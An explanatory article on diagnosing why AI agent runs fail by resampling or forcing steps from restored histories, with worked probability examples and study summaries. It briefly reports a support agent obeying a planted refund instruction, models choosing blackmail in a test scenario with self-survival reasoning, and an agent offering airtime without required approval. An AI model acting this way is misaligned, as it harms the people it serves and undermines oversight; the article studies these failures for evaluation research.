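# Resampling an AI agent's decision or forcing a different one: what each shows about why a run failed

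## An agent's run and what it means to change one step

Resampling and forcing are two ways to investigate why an AI agent failed at a task. An AI agent is a language model that works in steps. At each step it reads what has happened so far, chooses an action such as a database search or an email, and sees the result. When a run of fifty or a hundred steps ends badly, an investigator can go back to one of them and restart the agent from there. Resampling has the agent make that decision again, while in forcing the investigator chooses a different action and lets the agent carry on. The two methods test different things, and the choice between them can change which step the investigator blames.

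### Runs, histories and policies

A run starts with a task. At each step the agent takes an action, and its environment (the files, databases, websites and people it deals with) returns an observation, such as the output of a command or a customer's reply. The history h_k is everything the agent has seen and done up to and including step k:

h_k = (task, a_1, o_1, a_2, o_2, …, a_k, o_k)

Here a_1 is the first action, o_1 the observation that followed it, and so on. h_0 is the task alone.

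At the end, the run gets a score, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built 507 business tasks of this kind, including changing a booking and refunding part of an order. They score a run by inspecting the company's records afterwards. The right refund has to be there, and no other customer's order may have changed. They also grade the agent's closing message in only 30 of the tasks.

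The agent's policy is its rule for choosing its next action. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) after another from a probability distribution, so the policy is also a distribution, where π(a | h) is the probability that the agent takes action a when its history is h. The policy depends only on the history, so a fact in the database that the agent never looked up has no influence on what it does next.

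A recorded run is therefore one of many that the same agent could have produced. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Its agents spend a simulated working day in an office, and in one task the agent is a TV programming director whose local show, along with its advertiser, has lost its slot to a network broadcast. The agent may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing. OpenAI's Astra 6.2, the best agent in the test, did this task three times. It passed every check in one run but offered the airtime without approval in the other two, and in one of those it then tried to take the offer back. Across all tasks, Astra 6.2 succeeded at least once in three tries on 84.0% of them and all three times on 50.0%.

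Other benchmarks have the same gap. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.50% of runs on the tasks that Li and colleagues built, but it solved only 47.53% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which tests coding agents on unfamiliar codebases, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full credit on 47 tasks in at least one of five runs, and on nine tasks in all five. GPT-6 Astra did so on 36 and 15 tasks, respectively.

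Setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its draws are, to zero does not remove all the variation. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested this as part of a study of 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests that check the repair. Scores still varied between identical repeats, because rounding and the way servers batch requests also introduce randomness. Two runs of the same agent often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Each small difference then became part of the run's history and affected every later choice.

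Luck does not decide every task, though. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran one coding agent eight times on each of 150 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It solved 77 tasks all eight times and 28 never. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes. If an agent never solves a task, its chances are poor from the start, so no later step can have lowered them much. Asking which step mattered makes sense for tasks with mixed results. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) counts 515 pairs of a model and a task in which the model sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. Because the model and task are the same within each pair, the difference between a failed run and a successful one must come from something that happened during the run, rather than from the model's ability or the task's difficulty.

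### What a transcript leaves open

The common way to look for the cause of a failed run is to give the transcript to a person, or to a second language model acting as judge, and ask for the first mistake. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object that a reader of a finished transcript cannot tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They cite MAST, an earlier catalogue of agent failures, in which one of the listed faults, poor checking of the work, was also frequent in successful runs. If an agent skipped a check and failed, the transcript shows only the path the agent took, so a reader cannot tell from it whether the check would have prevented the failure. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, make the same argument about the reasoning a model writes before it answers,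 saying that a single sample is too little to support a causal claim when the model could have continued in many ways.

A failure may also appear long after its cause. Shen and colleagues separate the symptom, such as an error message or a failing test, from the cause, which may be a file that the agent misread earlier in the run. The cause can be harder to spot than the symptom, because a wrong idea can enter the run through an ordinary search command.

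Attempts to identify the step from the transcript have mostly failed so far. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) collects 1,140 long failed runs in which human annotators marked the root step. The best automatic method found that exact step in 24.1% of the runs, and its strongest competitor in 13.2%. However, these figures measure agreement with the annotators, who also had only the transcript.

Shen and colleagues instead restarted the agent from many points in 47 failed runs and measured how often it went on to succeed. Four judge models gave 188 answers about these runs, and only seven named the step where the chance of success fell most. That count probably understates the judges' accuracy a little, since in simulations the restart method itself found the exact step only 28% of the time. Their direct tests of 95 labelled steps are more reliable. They restarted the agent just before and just after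 each step, and at 64 of the steps they measured no fall in the chance of success.

### Changing one thing

Blaming a step means making a claim about what would have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) gives the basic form as "If event c had not occurred, event e would not have occurred". Nobody can go back and test such a claim for most events in history, but it is very often possible with a software agent.

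An intervention restores the history as it stood before a step, changes one thing, and lets the run proceed from there. *CausalFlow* (2026), for example, replaces one step of a failed run with an alternative and executes the later steps again. The new run, from the restored history to the end of the task, is called a continuation. During a continuation, the agent sees new observations and makes its own choices instead of replaying the old ones, so it may make the original mistake again.

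The change also has to come from outside the run; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an intervention as a suitably "exogenous" process. Comparing ordinary runs in which a support agent called in a human with those in which it did not could be misleading. The agent may have mostly called in a human after reading the company's rules, and the reading, not the human, may have improved the results. When both branches start from the same restored history, the agent has read the same things in each, so the reading can't explain a difference in their results.

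One continuation is only one random draw, so the investigator must run many and report the share that succeed. The investigator must also decide whether the branches get new random numbers or share the same ones, which *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) permits.

Restoring a history means returning the files, database entries and running programs to their old condition, as well as giving the model the old messages. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, require that any fixed sequence of actions have the same distribution of results from the restored copy as from the original. Shen and colleagues tested for this by running the recorded commands again in a fresh container and comparing every output and every changed file with the record. Of 94 runs, 70 (74%) passed. They discarded the rest, mostly because a program printed a value that differs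 each time.

A saved copy can look perfect and still be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test environment whose tools fail at random. The restored copies were identical in every stored field, and their continuations agreed with each other in all 24 cases. But they departed from the original run in nine cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 cases when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state lacked the current position in the computer's stream of random numbers, and restoring it removed the differences. No final score changed in these tests, and a fixed program stood in for the language model, so how much this problem affects real agents is still unknown.

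After restoring the history to the moment before step k, we can resample the agent's decision to study how much the outcome depended on that draw, or force a different decision to explore what would have happened if the agent had made it.

### The chance of success from a given point

Both questions are about probabilities of success, and two quantities are enough to state them.

The prefix value V(h_k) is the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from h_k. The action value Q(h_(k-1), a) is the probability of success if action a happens at step k and the policy decides everything after it. V leaves the next action to the agent, while Q fixes it. V is therefore the average of Q over the actions the agent might take, each weighted by how likely the agent is to take it:

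V(h_(k-1)) = Σ_a π(a | h_(k-1)) · Q(h_(k-1), a)

An investigator who resamples step k many times estimates V(h_(k-1)) and compares it with what happened after the agent's actual step. Forcing X at step k gives an estimate of Q(h_(k-1), X).

Both numbers depend on the agent and the number of steps left, as well as on the history. A better agent continuing from the same point would have a higher V. Shen and colleagues give each continuation only the steps that remained in the original run, so V can fall simply because the agent is running out of steps. In practice, both numbers are estimates. If the true value is 0.3, the share of successes among 32 continuations has a standard error of about 0.08, which makes 0.3 hard to tell from 0.2.

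### An invented example: the refund agent

This example adapts a scenario from *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026), and all its probabilities are invented. A customer-support agent receives a message containing a planted instruction to issue a refund. The company's rules don't allow this refund, so the run fails if the agent issues it.

At step 1, the agent either looks up the order or reads the refund rules. After a lookup, at step 2, it either decides to refund or escalates the case to a human. If it decides to refund, at step 3 it either issues the refund or aborts. The tools return the same answer every time, so each action leads to exactly one new history.

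```
h_0  the task, with the planted message
 ├─ 0.80  look up the order ──> h_1
 │    ├─ 0.95  decide to refund ──> h_2
 │    │    ├─ 0.98  issue the refund ──> h_3   certain failure
 │    │    └─ 0.02  abort                      certain success
 │    └─ 0.05  escalate to a human             success 0.90
 └─ 0.20  read the refund rules                success 0.90
```

The two branches marked 0.90 stand for further steps that the tree leaves out. For instance, an agent that has read the rules still gets the case wrong one time in ten.

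In the run under study, the agent looked up the order, decided to refund and issued the refund. This is the most likely run, with a probability of 0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.745.

The prefix values come from working backwards from the end. Once the refund is out, nothing can save the run. One step earlier there is still the small chance that the agent aborts, and each earlier value is the average of the branches that leave that point:

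| History | What has happened | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| h_3 | lookup, decision, refund issued | failure is certain | 0 |
| h_2 | lookup, decision to refund | 0.98 × 0 + 0.02 × 1 | 0.02 |
| h_1 | lookup | 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 | 0.064 |
| h_0 | nothing yet | 0.80 × 0.064 + 0.20 × 0.90 | 0.231 |

The tree also shows the action values. Q(h_1, escalate) is 0.90. Q(h_1, decide to refund) is 0.02, the same as V(h_2), because that decision always leads to h_2.

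Counting successes gives the same total for h_0. Out of 1,000 fresh runs, about 231 should succeed: 180 in which the agent read the rules first, 36 in which it looked up the order and then escalated, and 15 in which it had decided to refund but aborted at the last moment.

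## Resampling: drawing the decision again from the unchanged policy

To resample step k, an investigator restores h_(k-1), the history just before that step, and lets the agent decide again. The investigator doesn't change the agent's instructions or tell it that the last attempt failed. The agent then continues to the end of the task, and the run is scored as usual. The investigator repeats this K times, and the share of runs that succeed is an estimate of V(h_(k-1)).

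This works because the agent draws each action at its usual rate, and V(h_(k-1)) weights the actions by those same rates. In the refund example, resampling step 2 takes the agent back to h_1, just after the lookup. Of 1,000 continuations from there, about 950 again decide to refund, and 19 of those still succeed because the agent aborts at step 3. The other 50 escalate to a human, and 45 of them succeed. The total is 64 successes in 1,000, which matches V(h_1) = 0.064.

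### Keeping everything else the same

Shen and colleagues give the agent its recorded messages up to the restored point, with nothing added, and a new random seed. They save a copy of the working environment every five steps up to step 50 and every ten steps after that. To continue from step 23, they can load the copy from step 20 and replay only three commands. *ReplayRCA* (2026) saves no copies. It executes every recorded action again from the beginning and compares each observation with the original, byte for byte, before anyone intervenes. An exact comparison is practical there because the environment always returns the same result for the same action.

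The resampling procedure is easy to test at step 1, because resampling there amounts to running the task again and should give the same success rate as ordinary runs. Shen and colleagues made this comparison for five failed runs and found no significant difference in any. But they had only eight ordinary runs of each task, so they could have detected only a large error.

The policy, including its sampling settings, has to stay the same too. Setting the temperature to zero to make the continuations more repeatable can change how well the agent performs. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1.0 and 20.4% at zero, with the same surrounding software. Another model, Devstral-2, did about equally well at 0.2 and at zero. If the failed run used a temperature of 1.0, continuations at zero may give the wrong estimate of the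 original agent's chance of success.

### The agent often makes the same choice again

A new draw need not produce a new action. In the refund example, 95% of the redraws at step 2 repeat the factual action, meaning the one in the recorded run. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, study this kind of repetition. If an agent draws twice from the same history, the probability that the two actions agree is

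Σ_a π(a | h)²

which at h_1 is 0.95² + 0.05², or about 0.905.

They estimated this agreement by running agents ten times on each task and comparing the actions of any two runs that reached an equivalent situation. One task, in a text-based simulation of a house, was to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. At the start, five runs looked around and five went straight to a countertop, so 0.44 of the possible pairs of runs agreed. Agreement was 0.60 among the runs that had just looked around and 0.80 at the first countertop. All ten runs then went to a second countertop and took identical actions from there on. Resampling one of these last steps would probably have given the same action every time.

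All ten of those runs succeeded, but agreement does not guarantee success. In an online shopping simulation, Ma and colleagues also found high agreement on some tasks that the agent never solved. Resampling a step in such a task may produce the same failure.

How often an agent repeats itself also depends on what counts as the same action. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times each on 19 office-type tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, average similarity between runs was 0.87 for the sequence of tools used and 0.69 for the details passed to those tools, such as search terms and dates. These scores compare whole runs, which have different histories once they diverge, so agreement is probably higher when decisions are resampled from a single restored history.

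Yagubyan found no significant relation between the differences in detail and whether the agent got the task right, perhaps because many were like "Alice" versus "alice" in a search that ignores capitals. A redraw can therefore be worded differently and still be the same decision. Differences in the choice of tools did matter. Where the tool sequences were most consistent, 90.2% of runs were correct, compared with 61.2% in the rest.

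All these repeats of the original decision belong in the estimate, because V(h_(k-1)) describes what this agent would do if it came to the same point again, and most of the time it would do the same thing. Some researchers discard the repeats, but they are then estimating a different quantity.

### Why resampling is a "null intervention"

Resampling is one of five ways to change a run in Causal Agent Replay, the software that Shah wrote to find the step responsible for an agent's failure. The names of the operations begin with "do", after a notation that researchers on causation use for setting a variable from outside. Here is what each one could look like in the refund example:

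| Operation | What the investigator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| do_resample | has the unchanged policy draw the action again | the agent decides again after the lookup |
| do_action | chooses the action | the agent has to escalate |
| do_observation | replaces the result of a tool | the lookup returns "not eligible for a refund" |
| do_context | edits the history | the planted instruction disappears from the message |
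| do_policy | replaces the model from this step on | a different model decides what to do after the lookup |

After each of these, the agent makes all later decisions itself. (After do_policy, the new model makes them.)

Shah calls do_resample the "null intervention" because it leaves the agent's policy unchanged. The action still comes from π(a | h_(k-1)), as it did in the original run, and only the random draw is new. The other four operations insert something that the agent or its tools didn't produce at that point in the run.

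Resampling therefore has no effect on average. Of 1,000 fresh runs of the refund task, about 231 should succeed. If an investigator resampled step 2 in the 800 or so that began with the lookup, the expected number of successes would still be about 231, because on average as many successes would turn into failures as failures into successes. An effect appears only when the investigator picks a run known to have failed and compares it with what the agent usually achieves from the same point.

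Causal Agent Replay keeps all steps before k as they were, resamples step k, runs forward K times and estimates the probability of failure. The effect of step k is 1, representing the observed failure, minus this probability. Shah describes this effect as "the intrinsic causal sensitivity of the outcome to that step". In the refund run, the probability of failure is 0.769 when step 1 is resampled, 0.936 when step 2 is resampled and 0.98 when step 3 is resampled. The effects are 0.231, 0.064 and 0.02, which equal the prefix values V(h_0), V(h_1) and V(h_2).

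A high sensitivity shows only that the outcome depended on the draw, not that the agent chose badly. Suppose the agent can open only one of two identical-looking files and has to guess which contains a customer's address. If it guesses wrong, resampling that step rescues half of the continuations, even though the agent had no reason to prefer the other file.

### Resampling one step also redraws the later ones

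In the refund run, step 1, the lookup, has the largest effect, even though looking up an order is harmless and the agent made its mistake one step later, when it decided to refund. The lookup's effect is larger because a continuation from h_0 redraws the lookup and everything after it. Shah calls this a total effect, which includes every way the continuation can turn out differently, at step k or afterwards.

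The tree makes it possible to split each effect by what happened at the resampled step:

| Resampled step | Effect | From continuations that took another action there | From continuations that repeated the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, look up the order | 0.231 | 0.180 | 0.051 |
| 2, decide to refund | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.019 |
| 3, issue the refund | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0 |

More than a fifth of the effect at step 1 comes from continuations in which the agent looked up the order again, as before, and later escalated or aborted.

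When a resampled step has no influence, the whole effect comes from later steps. Suppose the agent had begun by greeting the customer, and the wording of the greeting made no difference to anything that followed. Resampling the greeting would still show an effect of 0.231, because the agent would go on to redraw the lookup, the decision and the refund. An investigator who blamed the step with the largest effect could therefore blame the greeting. For this reason, Shah uses a separate rule to name the step instead of relying on the size of the effect.

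Redrawing the later steps can also hide a decision's importance. Macar and colleagues found this when they resampled the reasoning of models that had chosen to blackmail someone in a test scenario, making 100 continuations for each sentence. A model that dropped an idea at one sentence often returned to it later, so the continuation was less of a change than it seemed. All kinds of sentences looked about equally important until the researchers counted only continuations in which the idea never returned. Sentences that laid out a plan then looked more important than the others, and sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect.

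### Resampling only the last decision

When the last step of a run is resampled, no later steps are redrawn, so any effect comes from that step alone. Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, resampled the last step in AgentClinic, a benchmark in which an agent plays a doctor. The agent questions a simulated patient, may order medical tests, and finally gives a diagnosis, which the benchmark compares with the correct one.

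For each of four models, the experiment used 20 cases that the model sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, with ten runs of each. Each run was restored to the moment before the diagnosis, and the same model diagnosed the case ten more times at the original temperature, giving 2,000 new diagnoses per model. The table shows how often a run's ten new diagnoses were all right or all wrong, how often they were mixed, and how often they were ambiguous, meaning that more than 20% but fewer than 80% were right.

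| Model | All ten right or all ten wrong | Mixed | Of all runs, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 40% | 60% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 52% | 28% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 61% | 39% | 17% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 95% | 5% | 3% |

In six out of ten runs, GPT-5-mini could reach either a right or a wrong diagnosis from the same interview. When one of these runs ended with a wrong diagnosis, the model still had a real chance of getting it right until the final turn. GPT-5.6-Terra's result was nearly always settled before the final turn, so to explain one of its failures, an investigator would usually have to look at the interview or the model's medical knowledge.

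The first column probably overstates how many outcomes were settled. If a run has a 5% chance of a right diagnosis, there is a 60% chance that all ten redraws will be wrong, and the run then looks certain to fail. The column also combines runs that were always right with runs that were always wrong, so it doesn't give the share of failed runs that could have succeeded on another draw.

These results also limit what anyone can learn from reading the transcript up to the last turn. Gill and colleagues calculated how well a perfect reader would do if they knew the exact share of correct redraws for every run. Given a successful and a failed run of the same case, this reader would rate the successful one higher only 89% of the time for GPT-5-mini, and 99% of the time for GPT-5.6-Terra.

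### How many continuations are enough

With K continuations, the standard error of the estimate is √(V(1 − V)/K), so halving it takes four times as many continuations. When the true value V is 0.3, ten continuations give a standard error of about 0.14.

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with small samples and with probabilities near 0 or 1, which are common in failed runs. Suppose an investigator resamples step 2 of the refund run 50 times and gets three successes. The estimate is 0.06 and its standard error is about 0.034, so the interval would run from −0.006 to 0.126, which includes negative values that a probability can't take.

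*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) describes the Wilson interval, which avoids this. For an observed share p̂, and with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

centre = (p̂ + z²/2K) / (1 + z²/K)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/K) · √(p̂(1 − p̂)/K + z²/4K²)

For three successes in 50, the centre is 0.091 and the half-width is 0.071, which gives an interval from 0.021 to 0.162. The interval contains the true value of 0.064, but it also includes values more than twice as high. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares several methods on simulated and real test results and also recommends the Wilson interval for yes-or-no outcomes.

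Causal Agent Replay reports a Wilson interval for the probability of failure and a bootstrap interval for the effect. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the recorded results to see how much the estimate varies. In its simplest form it breaks down if every continuation failed, since all the new samples then consist of failures as well and the interval has no width. The Wilson interval stays open in this case, as the third column shows:

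| Continuations | Standard error if V = 0.3 | Upper Wilson limit after no successes | Chance of never seeing an action of probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 77% |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 60% |
| 32 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 19% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.6% |

*ReplayRCA* uses five continuations for each estimate. An average over many failed runs can still be accurate, because the errors partly cancel. But for a single run, five failures out of five are compatible with a 43% chance of success.

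Comparing two steps takes even more continuations, because both estimates contain errors. An investigator needs about 67 continuations from each point to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between V(h_0) = 0.231 and V(h_1) = 0.064 at the 5% significance level. Detecting the smaller difference between V(h_1) = 0.064 and V(h_2) = 0.02 takes about 320 from each point.

To limit the number of continuations, Shen and colleagues start with eight at each of the widely spaced points and then add more where the success rate seems to fall. They still needed an average of 331 per failed run. When they repeated the first round at 30 points to check its stability, the median difference between the two estimates of the success rate was zero, but the largest was 0.38. *Before the Fall*, which compares an agent's chance of failing from a later point with its chance from the start, classed seven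 of 25 failed runs as unstable under replay. It recommends reporting such uncertainty rather than assigning every failure a root cause.

### Actions the agent almost never takes

More continuations give a better estimate of V, but many are needed to learn about a rare action. An action with probability p takes 1/p draws on average to appear. Escalation has a probability of 0.05 at step 2, so the investigator needs 20 draws on average to see it once, and 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

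One escalation is also too few to estimate how often escalating succeeds. With nine, the standard error of its success rate of 0.90 would be 0.10, but collecting nine takes about 180 continuations. In nearly all the others, the agent would again decide to refund.

The estimate of V doesn't show whether a better action was available. A value of 0.064 at h_1 could mean that escalating usually works but the agent seldom does it, as is true here, or that every available action succeeds 6.4% of the time. Making the agent escalate more often would help only in the first case. If an action would always succeed but the agent takes it only once in 10,000 draws, it adds just 0.0001 to V, and no realistic number of continuations would reveal it.

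## Forcing: putting a chosen action in place of the agent's own

To force an action at step k, an investigator restores h_(k-1) and executes an action of their own choice, a'. The action and its result go into the history as if the agent had chosen the action, and the agent makes all later decisions itself. The share of successes among K such continuations estimates Q(h_(k-1), a').

A comparison with resampling shows why. When the agent draws step k again, a continuation that begins with action a_k and observation o_k has the probability

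π(a_k | h_(k-1)) · P(o_k | h_(k-1), a_k) · π(a_(k+1) | h_k) · …

where P is the probability that the environment returns that observation. Forcing changes only the first factor, which becomes 1 for a' and 0 for every other action. The later factors stay as they were, so the average score is the agent's chance of success once a' has happened, and that is the definition of Q.

In the refund example, the investigator could make the agent escalate at step 2, and about 900 of 1,000 continuations would then succeed. Forcing is an efficient way to study rare actions like this one because the investigator doesn't have to wait for the agent to choose them. Nine forced continuations provide as much information about the effect of escalating as about 180 resampled ones, but they don't show how often the agent would choose to escalate.

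The estimate holds for one exact action. In *ReplayRCA*, 13 language models each read the same failed run, in which an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries and sent an inadequate email at the end. Each model could replace one action anywhere in the run's 44 steps, and the agent then continued five times:

| Forced action | Models that chose it | Successes out of five |
|---|---|---|
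| Step 43: send a different email | 9 | 5 for seven of the emails, 4 for the other two |
| Step 34: look up order O-53716 | 2 | 3 |
| Step 34: look up order O-13801 | 1 | 1 |
| Step 42: refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 |

Five continuations are too few to distinguish the two lookups, since the same success rate could easily produce three successes or one. But the best email and the changed refund clearly differ, although they are only one step apart. A result for one alternative is therefore weak evidence about the step in general, and it matters a great deal who picks the alternative and what they know.

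### Corrections from a model that knows the answer

Ideally, the investigator would force the correct action. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines its method in terms of an oracle that can supply a perfect action for any step. In practice, the oracle is another language model, DeepSeek-R1, which reads the whole failed run, any error messages and the correct answer to the task. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction to each step in turn, and the system reruns the later steps. The search stops at the first correction that leads to success and labels that step as the cause of the failure. This follows *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which defines the cause as the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

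The published prompt is less strict than this description. It has DeepSeek-R1 pick the mistaken step itself and write "Guidance on how to fix the error, NOT the complete solution". The text inserted into the run may therefore be advice to the agent rather than a finished action.

AgenTracer covers six systems in which several language models work together on coding, mathematics and general tasks. It produced 2,476 labelled failures, some of which the researchers created by planting errors in successful runs. They used the labels to train a small model to find the responsible step from a transcript. On 58 hand-collected failures with human labels, this model named the right step in 12 cases without being given the correct answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 11. One extra case is little evidence that the labels are good, though the trained model is probably much smaller than Claude Sonnet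 4.

*CausalFlow* also uses corrections from a language model that has seen the right answer. For each step of a failed run, the model receives the task, the earlier steps, the agent's wrong answer, the error logs and the correct answer "for reference only". It writes three small corrections to the step. If more than one works, the one that changes the fewest words becomes the repair.

However, most of these repairs never ran. Where no program could execute the later steps, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded:

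| Tasks | Failed runs | Repaired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP, short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) | executed |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 330 | 173 (52.4%) | predicted |
| SealQA Hard, questions that need web searches | 146 | 32 (21.9%) | predicted |
| MedBrowseComp, medical questions | 335 | 149 (44.5%) | predicted |

One passage in the appendix lists GSM8K as executed, but according to the main text and the description of the experiment, a model predicted the outcome. The headline figure of 555 repairs in 1,299 failures (42.7%) therefore includes 354 predicted repairs. The researchers checked 30 predicted repairs by hand on each of the two sets of web tasks. Excluding unclear cases, they agreed with 20 of 22 on SealQA Hard and 25 of 29 on MedBrowseComp. This check can catch a wrong grade, but only continuing the run can show what the agent would have done after the correction.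 The 201 repaired programs are much better evidence because they passed their tests.

### Edited plans and messages

In a multi-agent system, an investigator can also change the messages one agent sends another. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did this mainly with Magentic-One, in which a lead agent makes a plan and sends instructions to other agents, such as one that browses the web. A failed run often contains several plans, because the lead agent makes a new one when it gets stuck. DoVer splits the run where each new plan begins. For each part, it uses GPT-4o to guess what went wrong and rewrite either the plan or one instruction. It then restores the system's saved state from that point and continues the run three times with the new text.

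| Tasks | Edits tested | Continuations that succeeded | Edits with an inconclusive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench, web research | 72 | 17.6% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, general questions of mixed difficulty | 99 | 17.6% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus, mathematics, with a different agent system | 198 | 49.0% | not given |

All of these continuations ran to the end. Many were inconclusive because forcing a message does not ensure that the agent carries out what it asks. In one run, the edited instruction told the browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article and look for a link to a research paper. The agent had no way to jump there, so it scrolled down one page and never reached the link. The continuation gave a fair estimate of Q for sending the instruction, but it did not show whether reading the bottom of the page would have made the run succeed.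 When the researchers added a function for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, edited instructions solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

An edit is more informative when the agent follows it and the run still fails. In another run, GPT-4o blamed the browsing agent for not finding a data file about train passengers, though the agent had opened it. The edited instruction told the agent to open the file, the agent did so, and the run failed again. Ma and colleagues reasonably count this as a refutation of the diagnosis, because the agents carried out the proposed fix and it didn't help.

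### Planting an error in a successful run

An investigator can also force a bad action by replacing one good action in a successful run with a mistake, then seeing whether the agent fails. This makes it easy to produce failures with a known cause, since the investigator introduced the mistake.

AgenTracer uses this method for part of its data. DeepSeek-R1 receives a successful run and proposes a specific way to sabotage it, such as making a function return nothing instead of its result. If the run then fails, the sabotaged step becomes the label.

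*Who&When Pro* (Liu, Xi and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset built entirely from planted errors. Its pipeline replays the first part of a successful run exactly, inserts one error and lets the system continue. *ReCast* (2026), which trains a model on this dataset, says that it includes a run only if the inserted error made the run fail. The dataset contains 12,326 failed runs from 26 benchmarks, covering text, images and video.

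The exact replay addresses a weakness in earlier work. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, *Who&When Pro* criticizes AgenTracer for regenerating the whole run, because the steps before the planted error can then change too. If they do, the error is no longer the only difference between the successful run and the failed one. Nobody has reported how often this happens. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also point out that *Who&When Pro* gives no measurement of how closely its own replays match the original runs.

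A planted error that leads to failure suggests that Q is low for that error at that point. It doesn't show that agents make such errors on their own, or that their ordinary failures have one clear cause. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) searched failed runs on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, for a step that put the goal out of reach, and could confirm one by replay in only 11.1% of them. By contrast, every run in a dataset of planted errors has a responsible step by design.

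Planted errors may also be easier to find than naturally occurring ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which trains models to locate failures, leaves out the single-agent runs in *Who&When Pro* because scores on them are already near the maximum. Scores on the naturally occurring failures in LongRCA Bench are far lower, though the length of those runs and their human labels could also explain the gap. Still, a method that finds planted errors reliably may do much worse on ordinary failures.

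### "Some fix exists" and "fixes usually work"

An investigator who tests several alternatives at one step has to combine the results. *CausalFlow* takes the maximum, so a step's Causal Responsibility Score is 1 if at least one of the K corrections makes the run succeed, and 0 if none does.

A score of 1 is meant to show that some fix exists at this step. An average over the corrections would show how well they usually work. If one correction always succeeds and four others never do, the maximum is 1 and the average is 0.2. The maximum suits someone who wants to repair the run, because they need only one good correction. The average depends on the whole set. If a model adds five more bad corrections, the average falls to 0.1 even though the step hasn't changed.

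The trouble with the maximum is luck. Suppose a step is harmless, and the agent has a 10% chance of success from there whatever happens at this step. None of the corrections makes any difference. If each gets one continuation, the probability that at least one appears to rescue the run is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^K

and it grows quickly with K:

| Corrections tried (K) | Chance that the harmless step scores 1 | Expected average | Standard error of the average |
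|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 27% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 41% | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

Testing more corrections makes the average more accurate, but if the maximum is used, it also makes a harmless step more likely to be blamed. *CausalFlow* reports that its repair rate rose up to K = 3 and that raising K further added little. Real fixes and lucky runs would both produce that rise, so we can't tell from it how many of the repairs are real.

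Other figures from the same work suggest that the score may not single out a cause. In a test with five corrections per step, 615 steps from 100 failed GSM8K runs had at least two successful corrections, an average of about six steps per run. Elsewhere the paper reports that in most repaired runs only one or two steps scored 1. It doesn't explain how the test steps were selected, so the two results may not be comparable. But if correcting any one of six steps can repair a short run, finding one of them doesn't show where the agent went wrong.

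Testing a correction at each of many steps raises the chance of a lucky success, just as testing many corrections at one step does. AgenTracer tests one correction per step and stops at the first success. If the real error is at step 11 and a correction at each of the ten harmless steps before it has a 10% chance of a lucky success, the search will stop too early 65% of the time. Planting errors in successful runs has the opposite problem, because a harmless change looks fatal when the agent would have failed anyway. If the agent fails 20% of the time when rerun from any point in a successful run, at least one of three harmless changes will look fatal 49% of the time.

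Repeating the test reduces the chance of accepting a useless correction. *VERSE* (2026), a system for improving the software around an agent, accepts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. If a useless correction has a 10% chance of success in each replay, its chance of being accepted falls to 1%, and five such corrections together have a 4.9% chance of producing a false repair. However, a genuine correction that works half the time passes only one time in four. DoVer treats a diagnosis as confirmed when at least two of three continuations succeed. A useless edit passes this test 2.8% of the time if each continuation has a 10% chance of success, and 22% of the time if each has a 30% chance.

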